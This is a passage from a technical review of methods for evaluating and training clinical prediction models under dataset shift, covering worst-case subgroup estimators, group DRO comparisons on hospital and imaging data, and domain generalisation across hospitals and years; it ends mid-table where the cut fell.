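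Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) dispute that this estimator is debiased. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, which expands a 2021 paper with a closely related estimator, they argue that estimating the thresholds separately introduces an error that needs its own correction, and that the published proof is wrong. The objection may matter less than it sounds, because the CVaR formula is at its minimum when the threshold is right, so a small error in the threshold hardly changes the result. While specialists disagree about the proof, it would still be sensible to test the interval on simulated data, where the true worst case is known, before relying on it.

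Any such estimator is less reliable when the fraction is small. The worst 5% of 10,000 patients is only 500 people, and if 2.1% of them have the disease, that is about ten cases. The second model may also smooth over the high losses of a rare group, which makes the worst case look better than it is. Subbaswamy and colleagues also point out that emergency department data cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

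### The two-hospital sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained on the rest. The shifting variable was whether doctors ordered laboratory tests, and the fixed ones were demographics and whether the patient had sepsis.

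To check the estimate, the researchers used 96,574 encounters from Hospital B, which is in the same health network as Hospital A. The ordering rate was 11% at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, mainly because doctors at Hospital B measured lactate more often. The worst-case 39% of patients at Hospital A also had an ordering rate of 23%, so they expected accuracy at Hospital B to be no lower than the estimate for that subsample. Accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval.

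This is a good result for a method that used no patient records from Hospital B, only its ordering rate. But it comes from one pair of hospitals in one network, and the agreement may be partly luck, since a worst-case estimate only has to be at least as bad as the actual result, not close to it. Sepsis was also more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%, and the method had kept the sepsis rate fixed. That difference alone would lower the accuracy of a model that never diagnosed sepsis from 97.9% to 97.2%, so some of the fall at Hospital B may have had nothing to do with test ordering.

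The researchers then compared the ordinary model with one trained with the surgery estimator to be stable under changes in test ordering. The stable model's advantage grew as the fraction shrank, but it was statistically significant only at fractions of 10% or less. At 10%, some ordering decisions become ten times as common. So the study does not show that the more robust training was worthwhile for a change like the one between these two hospitals.

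They also compared the ordinary model with qSOFA, a simple score that doctors use to spot patients who are deteriorating. The model was more accurate in each of its own worst subsamples, and the researchers concluded that it was safe relative to standard care. Accuracy is a poor basis for that conclusion. Because the sepsis rate is fixed, a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every subsample, so it would look accurate and stable. A score that raises many alarms could be less accurate even if it found more of the patients with sepsis. The method also works with other losses, and one that counts a missed case more heavily than a false alarm would have made a better comparison.

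Users can also learn from the subsamples by examining who is in them. As the fraction shrank, the correlation between having a test ordered and having sepsis weakened. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model would perform worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, and suggest that findings like this could become warnings on a model's label. They add that even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

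A shift in $W$ represents a change of policy only if the fixed variables $F$ include whatever led doctors to order the test. In this study, they did not include vital signs. If doctors order lactate tests for feverish patients, a subsample with more tested patients also has more feverish ones, but a hospital that starts testing everyone has no more feverish patients than before. The estimate could then be too high or too low.

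### Worst cases that no hospital would produce

In the last row of the table for the hospital with 1,000 patients, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick one. Thams, Oberst and Sontag, in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, object to the worst-subsample method because it allows such cases. In their simulation, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The worst 20% of patients, or any fraction below 27%, can therefore consist entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones. A user who chose 20% as a seemingly moderate value would get a bound for a testing policy that no hospital would adopt.

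They propose to limit how far the log-odds of testing may move instead. Let $p$ be the present probability that doctors order the test for a patient of a given age and disease status, and $q$ the probability under the new policy. Then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\delta_0+\delta_1Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. The number $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. In the simulation, $\delta_0=2$ with $\delta_1=0$ raises testing from 27% to 73% among healthy patients and from 73% to 95% among sick ones. By keeping $\delta_1$ close to zero, the user excludes policies under which doctors test the healthy and neglect the sick.

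Reweighting the existing patients gives the loss for any particular shift. But large weights make the estimate noisy, and searching for the worst shift is hard when many mechanisms can change at once. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the shift. For a single change $\delta$ that applies to everyone, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+g\,\delta+\tfrac12H\delta^2,\qquad g=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid A,Y)\big],\quad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,(O-p)^2\mid A,Y)\big].$$

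Here $O$ is 1 if doctors ordered the test and 0 otherwise, and $A$ is age. The slope $g$ is positive if, among patients of the same age and disease status, the model does worse on those who were tested. Both $g$ and $H$ are averages over the existing patients, so no weights are needed. With several changes and a limit on their combined size, finding the worst combination is a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

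At the hospital with 1,000 patients (ignoring age), $g$ is 0.027 and $H$ is 0.048. If the odds of testing double for everyone, the approximation gives an error of 9.5%, and the true error is 9.7%. If the odds rise tenfold, the approximation gives 25%, and the true error is 31%. The approximation is good for small shifts but can underestimate the error for large ones, which a hospital would worry about most.

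In the simulation by Thams and colleagues, a small increase in testing slightly improved the model's performance and a large increase worsened it, but a decrease did more harm than an increase of the same size. When $\delta_0$ was limited to between −2 and 2, the approximation identified the true worst shift.

Their main experiment used computer-generated images of faces. They trained a network to classify gender and allowed 31 conditional probabilities to change, such as how often older women are bald. They could measure the true accuracy under any shift by generating new images. The network was originally 91.2% accurate. The worst shifts found by the quadratic approximation lowered its accuracy to 87.4% on average, compared with 88.9% for those found by reweighting, and were more harmful in 96 of 100 repetitions. The approximation also predicted accuracy more reliably. It predicted 86.3%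 for its own shifts, close to the true 87.4%, whereas reweighting predicted 82.1% for shifts under which the true accuracy was 88.9%. The search by reweighting had apparently selected shifts for which its estimate happened to be badly wrong.

Neither experiment used patient data, so the evidence so far is about computation rather than medicine. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence if the declared shifts leave out an important one. The user still has to choose a limit, but a clinician would probably find it easier to judge whether the odds of testing might double than to choose what fraction of patients to consider.

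### Every group above a certain size

The fraction is easier to choose when the concern is patient groups rather than a policy. In Li and colleagues' method, the user chooses core attributes, such as age and race, and a minimum group size. The method then estimates the highest average loss in any group of at least that size that the attributes can define. In one of their examples, the error of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied substantially between combinations of age and race. Checking each attribute separately would not have revealed this. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, Li and colleagues set the minimum size to that of the smallest such group, which is 5% of the data. The estimate then also covers groups of that size that nobody thought to name.

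A user who doesn't want to choose a group size in advance can set an acceptable loss and find the smallest group size at which the worst-case loss is acceptable. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 patients accepts an error of 20%. Every group that makes up at least 32.5% of patients meets that standard if test and disease status together define the groups, and the threshold falls to 24% if only the test flag defines them. Neither figure would reassure the hospital, because a large minority of its patients could have an error above 20%.

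Evaluating a model in this way is much easier than training one for the same worst case. The input-only training of Duchi and colleagues requires solving a problem with $n^2$ unknowns at every step. For evaluation, Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under conditions similar to those of Subbaswamy and colleagues. They also give a bound that holds when the attributes are as complex as an image. This bound depends on how well the second model predicts losses on new patients, not on the number of attributes. Part of it shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that part takes 16 times as many patients.

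The group with the highest loss may simply be harder to predict, as Pfohl and colleagues warn. Running a second model on the same group, as in the comparison with qSOFA, helps show whether a better prediction was possible.

Performance measured on a small group may be badly wrong by chance. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) proposes adding synthetic test cases. In its experiments, the largest errors in estimated subgroup performance were smaller with synthetic data than with the real test data alone. Synthetic cases could therefore make a search for weak groups more reliable, but they cannot make up for kinds of patients missing from the data.

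### Estimating performance from published statistics

A worst case covers many hospitals, but a hospital considering a model mainly wants to know how the model would perform on its own patients. The hospital can often share a few averages even if it cannot share records. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, reweight the developer's patients as little as possible so that their averages match the hospital's, then measure the model's performance on the reweighted patients. Sutter and colleagues use the same kind of weights for training. El-Hay and Yanover's method gives an estimate for one hospital instead of a bound, and it can estimate AUC, which the worst-case guarantees do not cover.

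The method assumes that every kind of patient at the other hospital also appears in the developer's data, and that the other hospital's population resembles the one that fits the published statistics with the least change from that data. Medical papers often report averages separately for patients with and without the outcome, which lets the method detect some concept shifts. In simulations where the inputs affected the outcome differently in the two settings, the AUC was about 0.84 in the original setting and 0.73 in the new one. The estimate was off by 0.011 on average when correlations between inputs were similar across settings, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly, because the published averages contained no information about correlations.

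El-Hay and Yanover also tested it on British primary care records, training models to predict surgery or death within three years in patients with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. When they trained on English patients and tested on patients in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the estimated AUC was much closer to the actual AUC than the English AUC was. In a harder test, they estimated how well existing scores would predict stroke in women with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in databases they had no access to. For one score, the confidence interval included the actual AUC in three of six databases, and in two more the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British AUC was.

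El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025) later tested the method on a larger scale in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*. They report that 95% of the estimated AUCs were within 0.03 of the actual value. For calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate, 95% of the estimates were within 0.08. An error of 0.03 in the AUC is small enough to be useful. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, reports that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested a model on patients from elsewhere. More than two-thirds of the studies in that review included no such test.

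The review suggests that these falls may be due to differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, data coding and clinical workflows. Reweighting is best suited to differences in patients. If the other hospital's lactate analyser reads low, reweighting will give more weight to patients who really had less lactate in their blood, so it will estimate how the model performs on healthier patients rather than on readings from a different analyser.

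A hospital can sometimes measure how a model performs on its own past patients instead of estimating the worst case. The actual AUCs in the stroke test came from Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*. They used a network of institutions that store their records in a common format, so each can run the same analysis on its own patients without sharing the records. Testing a published model elsewhere generally takes three years or more, and they report that the network can do it across several countries in days. A hospital in such a network would need a worst-case estimate only for changes that have not happened yet.

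## Does robust training improve predictions for the patient groups that fare worst?

Robust training on hospital records has rarely improved predictions for the patient groups that fare worst. In a large comparison, Pfohl and colleagues found that ordinary training on all patients' data was, with few exceptions, the best method for every group they examined.

### A comparison on three databases

The comparison covered five prediction tasks. For 212,140 inpatients at Stanford, the models used each patient's history up to admission to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. For patients in two intensive-care databases (21,139 in one and 30,680 in the other), the models used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at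 a time.

The study compared ordinary training with four alternatives. The first trained a separate model for each group, and the second gave every group an equal share of each training batch. The third kept ordinary training but chose the model's settings, and when to stop training, by the results in the worst group. The fourth was group DRO, in five forms: the original algorithm, two versions that adjust each group's loss for the group's size, one that adjusts for how common the outcome is, and one that sets the groups' weights by their AUC.

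The ordinary model predicted deaths at Stanford with an AUC of 0.827 and a calibration error (the average gap between predicted risks and observed rates) of 0.27 percentage points. The table lists the improvements on that model whose 95% confidence intervals in the paper exclude zero.

| Method | Patients | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in each batch | Black | Calibration error −0.35 points | −0.89 to −0.048 |
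| Separate models | Aged 18–30 | Calibration error −0.30 points | −0.52 to −0.058 |
| Separate models | Aged 30–45 | Calibration error −0.27 points | −0.44 to −0.16 |
| Selection by worst age group's AUC | All | AUC +0.0067 | 0.0012 to 0.016 |
| Selection by worst racial or ethnic group's AUC | All | AUC +0.0072 | 0.0013 to 0.016 |
| Selection by worst-group AUC | Women | AUC +0.0070 | 0.00019 to 0.015 |
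| Selection by worst-group AUC | Other race or ethnicity | AUC +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |
| Group DRO | Aged 75–90 | Calibration error −0.37 points | −0.57 to −0.045 |

(Selecting by the worse sex's AUC also raised the overall AUC by 0.0067, but the printed interval, 0.0083 to 0.014, doesn't contain that estimate and is probably a misprint.)

These gains are small, and some may be due to chance. With 13 groups and three measures, each method has 39 comparisons, so about two intervals would exclude zero even if the method had no effect. Some gains also came with worse results elsewhere. Selecting by worst-group AUC raised the overall calibration error. Group DRO with age groups improved calibration for the oldest patients, but younger patients had higher losses, worse calibration and lower AUCs than under ordinary training.

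Results on the other four tasks were similar. For long stays, separate models and some forms of DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss. No method improved predictions of readmission. In intensive care, ordinary training did best overall and for each group.

Robust training probably helped little because the Stanford models were flexible neural networks whose inputs included age, sex, race and ethnicity, so they could fit one group well without becoming less accurate for another. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that it might do more for simpler models, smaller datasets or very small groups. They also grouped patients by one attribute at a time, which can hide poor predictions for people with a combination of attributes, such as older Black women, or for kinds of patients that the records do not distinguish.

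The study also had little power to detect improvements in small groups. About 170 of the Stanford patients aged 18–30 died in hospital, and only about 42 of them would have been in the test data. The confidence interval for that group's AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.80, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the alternatives that kept ordinary training typically did better than DRO and needed less tuning. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the groups that fare badly, or finding inputs that make their outcomes easier to predict. They add that their results do not show that ordinary training is enough for equitable care.

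### Which group fares worst?

Robust training needs a measure of how badly each group is doing, and different measures can pick out different groups. As noted earlier, the logarithmic loss depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A model that knows only an age group's death rate $r$ has an expected loss of

$$-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

The table gives this loss for each age group at Stanford, along with the ordinary model's AUC.

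| Age | Died in hospital | Loss from knowing only the death rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 0.69% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–45 | 0.61% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–55 | 1.79% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–65 | 2.51% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–75 | 2.91% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–90 | 4.08% | 0.170 | 0.73 |

The oldest patients have the highest loss, but the youngest have an equally poor AUC. Their calibration errors are also close, at 0.63 points for the youngest and 0.68 for the oldest. But the error is 91% of the death rate in the youngest group and only 17% in the oldest, so a doctor who reads the predicted risks could reasonably say that the model serves the youngest patients worst.

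Group DRO on the raw loss would still give more weight to the oldest patients. If the two groups' losses stayed at 0.041 and 0.170 and the step size were 1, the older group would have 13 times the younger group's weight after 20 rounds.

The version that adjusts for the outcome's frequency subtracts the loss in the third column from each group's actual loss. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 0.038 for the youngest patients and 0.150 for the oldest. The adjusted losses are −0.003 and −0.020, so the youngest now get more weight. This isn't clearly right either, because the youngest group's loss can fall at most 0.041 below its third-column value, and a group with a rare outcome therefore tends to look badly served. The adjustment was also noisy, because the researchers re-estimated it from each batch of 512 patients. A random batch contains about 60 patients aged 18–30, and in about two-thirds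 of batches none of them died.

The AUC-guided version gives more weight to groups with a low AUC but still trains the model to reduce the logarithmic loss. An AUC calculated within one age group doesn't measure calibration or how well the model ranks older patients against younger ones. When the researchers grouped patients by age, this version did the most harm of the five, and the version that adjusts for the outcome's frequency did the least. When they grouped patients by sex or by race and ethnicity, all five performed similarly.

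In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormality. At a fixed threshold, it missed illness more often in Black patients than in White patients, but it also raised false alarms less often for healthy Black patients than for healthy White patients. Neither AUC nor calibration differed significantly between the two groups. Which group the network serves worse therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

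### Predicted risks at a treatment threshold

Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold, so they need accurate risks as well as a good ranking. Reweighting can make the risks less accurate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have a 10% risk of stroke and the other 200 have a 20% risk, but the model's inputs don't distinguish the two groups. Ordinary training predicts 12% for everyone. Group DRO predicts 20% for everyone, because that minimises the loss in the higher-risk group (0.50), and the loss in the other group is still lower (0.36).

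If doctors treat patients whose predicted stroke risk is above 15%, they treat nobody when they use the ordinary model and everybody when they use the robust one. A 15% threshold implies that leaving one future stroke patient untreated is as bad as treating 5.7 people unnecessarily ($0.85/0.15$). Treating everyone reaches 120 future stroke patients but also treats 880 others unnecessarily, which is as bad as missing 155 stroke patients. Treating nobody misses 120, so by the doctors' own standard the robust model leads to a worse result. Treating only the 200 higher-risk patients would be better than either, but that requires an input that identifies them.

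The distortion is more general when weights depend on the outcome, as they can when developers group patients by outcome or reweight individual patients by their loss. If each patient who dies counts $k$ times as much as one who survives, a true risk $p$ becomes a predicted risk $p'$ with

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $k=10$, the model predicts 17% for a patient whose risk is 2%. A predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 1.1%, so doctors who meant to treat patients above 10% would treat everyone above 1.1%. The ranking doesn't change, so the error doesn't show up in the AUC. A developer who knows $k$ can divide the predicted odds by it. But in robust training the weights change from round to round and may differ between kinds of patients, so recalibrating the finished model on unweighted data is safer.

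The developer should check the result in each group. Zhang and colleagues point out that one threshold on the predicted risk corresponds to a similar true risk in every group only if the predictions are well calibrated.

### Medical images

Robust training has done little better on images. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 algorithms, including group DRO, by training more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of X-rays, eye and skin photographs, CT and MRI scans. No algorithm was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups, whether the test data came from the training source or elsewhere. The highest-ranked method for overall and worst-group AUC, SWAD, averages the network's weights from different points in training and doesn't use group labels.

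Choosing between ordinary models by their worst-group AUC did help. Of the three selection rules compared, this rule had an average rank of about 1.5 for worst-group AUC, significantly better than the 2.5 for choosing by overall performance, and the overall AUC was not significantly lower. The benefit is not assured, because a similar rule at Stanford raised the overall AUC but not the worst-group AUC. But a hospital that already compares several models can easily try this rule, since it requires no new training method.

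Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on two large collections of chest X-rays. Neither group DRO nor any other method did significantly better for the worst group than ordinary training on data balanced across groups. Methods that penalise differences between groups made the error rates equal only at penalties that worsened the model for every group. Wrong labels are a particular problem for robust training. The diagnoses in this study came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and earlier evaluations had found the software unreliable at identifying X-rays without abnormalities.

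Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a seemingly more favourable result in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Group DRO and some other methods closed this gap while keeping about the same AUC.

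The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. A developer can equalise the shares of missed cases by raising the predicted risks in one group and lowering them in another, without ranking anyone more accurately. That would distort calibration. Yang and colleagues found such a trade-off for X-rays without abnormalities, where models with a smaller gap in error rates between age groups tended to have a larger gap in calibration (a correlation of −0.85). Some conflict is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group, because an imperfect model cannot be calibrated in each group while matching the groups on both the average predicted risk of sick patients and that of healthy patients.

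The smaller gaps also often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient attribute, whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relation was weak. One model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women. The group DRO guarantee does not rule this out, because it assumes that the data within each group stay the same.

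Most of these experiments used networks that are now old. *FairMedFM* (2024) benchmarks 20 foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data before developers adapt them to a task. It describes research on the fairness of such models in medical imaging as still in its infancy.

### Brain scans with too few older people

Group DRO did help in some experiments on brain scans. In *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict a person's sex from UK Biobank MRI scans, after deliberately leaving out most of the participants over 55. Group DRO improved the results for the worst-off age group, even compared with ordinary training that already oversampled small groups. The researchers had also tuned the penalty on the network's weights, which Sagawa and colleagues had found essential.

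The improvement was marginal when older people made up 1% of the training data (52 people) or none of it. It also depended on how age was related to the outcome. In a second task, the network had to recognise people with a large volume of white matter hyperintensities (bright areas on the scan that are more common in older people). Group DRO helped when older people were scarce but made up more than 1% of the data. It did not help when younger people were scarce. It also failed when the researchers made sex a misleading predictor by building a training set in which most people with large volumes were older men. In a task of predicting age, group DRO was too unstable to use.

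Synthetic scans helped more. The researchers trained a generator to alter real scans to look like those of an older person or someone of the other sex. When the age model's training data contained no men, adding these scans cut the average error in predicting men's ages from 5.1 to 3.9 years. But the generator was trained on another 15,000 participants, including men, so the information about men still came from real data. A hospital without such a collection could not expect the same gain.

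### Survival models and outliers

Robust training is harder for survival models. In the Cox model, the loss for a patient who dies depends on everyone still under observation at that time, so changing one patient's weight also changes other patients' losses. Hu and Chen's robust Cox model deals with this by splitting the sample. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, keep the sample whole and adjust two sets of weights, neither of which requires group labels. The first reduces the influence of suspected outliers, as DORO does for simpler losses, and the second gives more weight to the worst-off fraction of the remaining patients.

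Their simulations show a case in which robust training can help. They trained linear models on 500 patients, 10% of whom belonged to a minority in which several inputs had the opposite effect on survival, so no single linear model could fit both groups. The ordinary Cox model had a C-index of 0.787 overall but only 0.458 in the worse group, where it ranked patients worse than chance. Hu and Chen's method raised the C-index in the worse group to 0.537 but lowered it overall to 0.716. When about 2% of the training patients were outliers, that benefit almost disappeared. Hu and Chen's method then reached 0.469 in the worse group and 0.628 overall, compared with 0.522 and 0.737 for the new method at its best setting.

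The researchers also used two real datasets, covering 1,793 breast cancer patients and 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. They divided the cancer patients into four groups by age and tumour type, and the residents into four by age and sex. To create outliers, they took the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and replaced their survival times with ones typical of low-risk patients. The table shows the results for linear models. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

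| Data | Worst-group C-index, ordinary Cox | Worst-group C-index, Hu and Chen | Worst-group C-index, new method | Brier score, ordinary Cox | Brier score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.575 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.167 | 0.186 |
| Breast cancer, with outliers | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.613 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Minnesota | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.631 | 0.093 | 0.120 |
| Minnesota, with outliers | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.631 | 0.100 | 0.119 |

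The new method's clearest gain was on the breast cancer data with outliers. This gain is less certain than it looks from the averages, because worst-group results varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between runs. The smallest group of cancer patients had only about 27 people in each test set. The outliers were also artificial, and unusually harmful because they reversed the outcomes of the patients at highest risk. Without outliers, the new method brought no gain when the researchers replaced the linear models with small neural networks. The worst-group C-index on the cancer data was then 0.575 with the new method and 0.584 with the ordinary networks. On the Minnesota data, it was 0.605 with the new method and 0.608 with the ordinary networks.

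For the linear models, the new method had a higher (worse) Brier score than ordinary training in all four comparisons. In the Minnesota data without outliers, it improved the worst-group C-index by 0.002 but worsened the Brier score by 29%. That would be a bad tradeoff for doctors who tell patients their chances of survival.

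## Does robust training help when a model moves to another hospital or a later year?

Robust training has seldom made clinical models more accurate at other hospitals or in later years. In one comparison across sites and another across years, group DRO did about as well as ordinary training on the pooled data. Two newer methods also use data from a hospital's current patients. Their developers report gains over ordinary training, but nobody else appears to have repeated the tests.

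Researchers usually study this problem as domain generalisation, which means training a model on data from several settings so that it predicts well in an unseen one. Group DRO treats each training site or period as a group, so its guarantee covers mixtures of those groups. Most other methods look for patterns that hold in every training setting and have no declared set of shifts that they protect against.

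### Tests across regions and X-ray collections

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven other methods. Of these, only Group DRO minimises a worst-case risk. VREx and RVP are closely related to it and penalise differences in loss between the training sites. IRM, IGA and CORAL train the model to use internal features that behave alike at every site, and MLDG simulates moves to a new site during training.

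The first task was to predict whether intensive-care patients in the United States would die in hospital. The researchers trained models on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on patients from the South. The second task was to recognise abnormalities in chest X-rays. They trained models on two American collections and tested them on one from another country.

They also altered the intensive-care data in three ways:

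- **False marker.** They added a yes-or-no input that matched the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions, but for only 10% in the South.
- **Distorted weight.** They added noise to patients' recorded weights. On average, it made patients who died look heavier in the training regions and lighter in the South.
- **Sampling by sex.** They dropped patients until 60% to 80% of the men and 5% to 15% of the women in each training region died. In the South, 10% of the men and 50% of the women died.

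The table gives AUCs at the test site. The last column is for an ordinary model trained on that site's own data.

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best other method | Trained at the test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, unaltered data | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.876 (MLDG) | 0.852 |
| X-rays, eight findings | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.857 (IRM) | 0.894 |
| X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.756 (CORAL) | 0.841 |
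| Deaths, false marker | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.963 |
| Deaths, distorted weight | 0.556 | 0.614 | 0.655 (RVP) | 0.959 |
| Deaths, sampling by sex | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.782 (IGA) | 0.886 |

Robust training had nothing to fix in the unaltered intensive-care data, because the pooled model did better in the South than a model trained there. The X-rays are a fairer test, since moving to the foreign collection clearly reduced accuracy. Group DRO made little difference to either X-ray task. CORAL did better than ordinary training on pneumonia but slightly worse on the eight findings together.

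All seven methods beat ordinary training under the false marker, but they still ranked patients worse than chance. RVP's lead of 0.099 under the distorted weight was the clearest gain, at about three times the standard deviation across the five repetitions. Group DRO's lead there was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.080. When the researchers strengthened the distortion in the training regions, every method had an AUC below 0.3.

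Group DRO's guarantee could not have covered these artificial shifts, because it applies only to mixtures of the training regions. In the South the marker was wrong for 90% of patients, but in any mixture of the training regions it is wrong for at most 20%. A model that relies on the marker therefore has a low loss even in the worst training region, so training does not discourage the model from using it.

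The choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of method. For the figures above, the researchers chose each model's settings using held-out patients from the training regions. When they instead used a separate group of hospitals, where the false marker was no better than chance, ordinary training's AUC in the South rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and group DRO's from 0.317 to 0.677. IRM did best, at 0.733. However, the researchers had designed this validation group to lie between the training regions and the South, and a developer could rarely count on finding one like it.

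When both used the same kind of selection rule, group DRO scored higher than ordinary training on both X-ray tasks, by 0.015 on the eight findings and 0.033 on pneumonia. But with its better selection rule, ordinary training scored 0.862 on the eight findings, compared with 0.860 for group DRO. The difference on pneumonia is no larger than the standard deviations.

In the test with sampling by sex, adding sex as an input lowered the AUC of ordinary training from 0.766 to 0.652 and that of group DRO from 0.776 to 0.657. The relation between sex and death reversed in this test. Blaas and colleagues recommend giving diagnostic models the patient's age, but their argument assumes that the age mix changes while the disease rate at each age stays the same.

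Zhang and colleagues point out that a hospital can often train a model on its own records, and this approach beat domain generalisation in almost all of their tests. They still consider domain generalisation useful when a model may run anywhere in the world, provided the training sites are as diverse as possible.

### How much performance varies between hospitals

Comparing whole regions can hide differences between hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used the same public database as the mortality test above. From the 179 hospitals left after exclusions, they selected the ten with the most intensive-care stays. They trained a logistic regression on each hospital's data and tested it at the other nine, then did the same with the four regions.

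| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays sampled from each setting | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| Median AUC in the new setting | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Middle half of AUCs | 0.778 to 0.832 | 0.795 to 0.813 |
| Median change in AUC after the move | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Median calibration slope | 0.853 | 0.968 |
| Middle half of slopes | 0.725 to 0.983 | 0.904 to 1.018 |

AUC typically fell only slightly when a model moved between hospitals, but some moves caused much larger losses. Models from the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087. Results from one pair of hospitals, as in the sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence about another pair.

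A calibration slope below 1 means the model's low predicted risks are too low and its high ones too high. If a predicted risk of 50% is correct, then at the median slope of 0.853 a predicted risk of 1% corresponds to an actual risk of about 2%, and a predicted risk of 90% to about 87%. A doctor who used the model to decide which patients need less monitoring would underestimate the risk of the safest-looking patients by about half.

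Models trained on a whole region lost almost no performance when they were moved, which fits the finding that the South was hardly a shift. Larger samples may explain part of this improvement. The models missed a larger share of deaths in some racial and ethnic groups than in others, and pooling also reduced the median difference from 9 percentage points to 4.

Singh and colleagues did not test robust training, but their results suggest that it should help a developer with data from one or two hospitals more than one with data from dozens. However, group DRO needs data from several hospitals to form its groups, and a developer who has that data can get much of the benefit by pooling it.

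### Twelve years at one hospital

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of robust training under changes over time in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and divided the patients into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Their neural networks predicted four outcomes four hours after admission: a long stay, death within a week, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week.

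The shift to later years affected the four predictions differently. It harmed sepsis prediction most, where the AUC of a model trained on data from 2008–2010 fell by 0.090 in 2017–2019. Ordinary training on all the data from 2008 to 2016 recovered part of such losses, raising AUC by up to 0.049.

The researchers compared this updated ordinary model with group DRO, which was again the only DRO method and used the three earlier periods as its groups. They also compared it with IRM and three methods that make the data from different periods look alike to the network. Those three can also use unlabelled records, and the researchers tried giving them up to 1,500 from 2017–2019.

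Guo and colleagues found that none of the methods produced a more robust model. Some methods did significantly better than ordinary training and others significantly worse, but the researchers describe all the differences as small. In their abstract, they report AUC differences from −0.003 to 0.050 without stating whether a positive difference means better or worse performance. A difference of 0.050 would be as large as the benefit of adding six years of data, so "small" may understate the largest difference.

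They also worked out what the sepsis results would mean for 100 intensive-care patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on predicted risks above 10%.

| Training data | Test period | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
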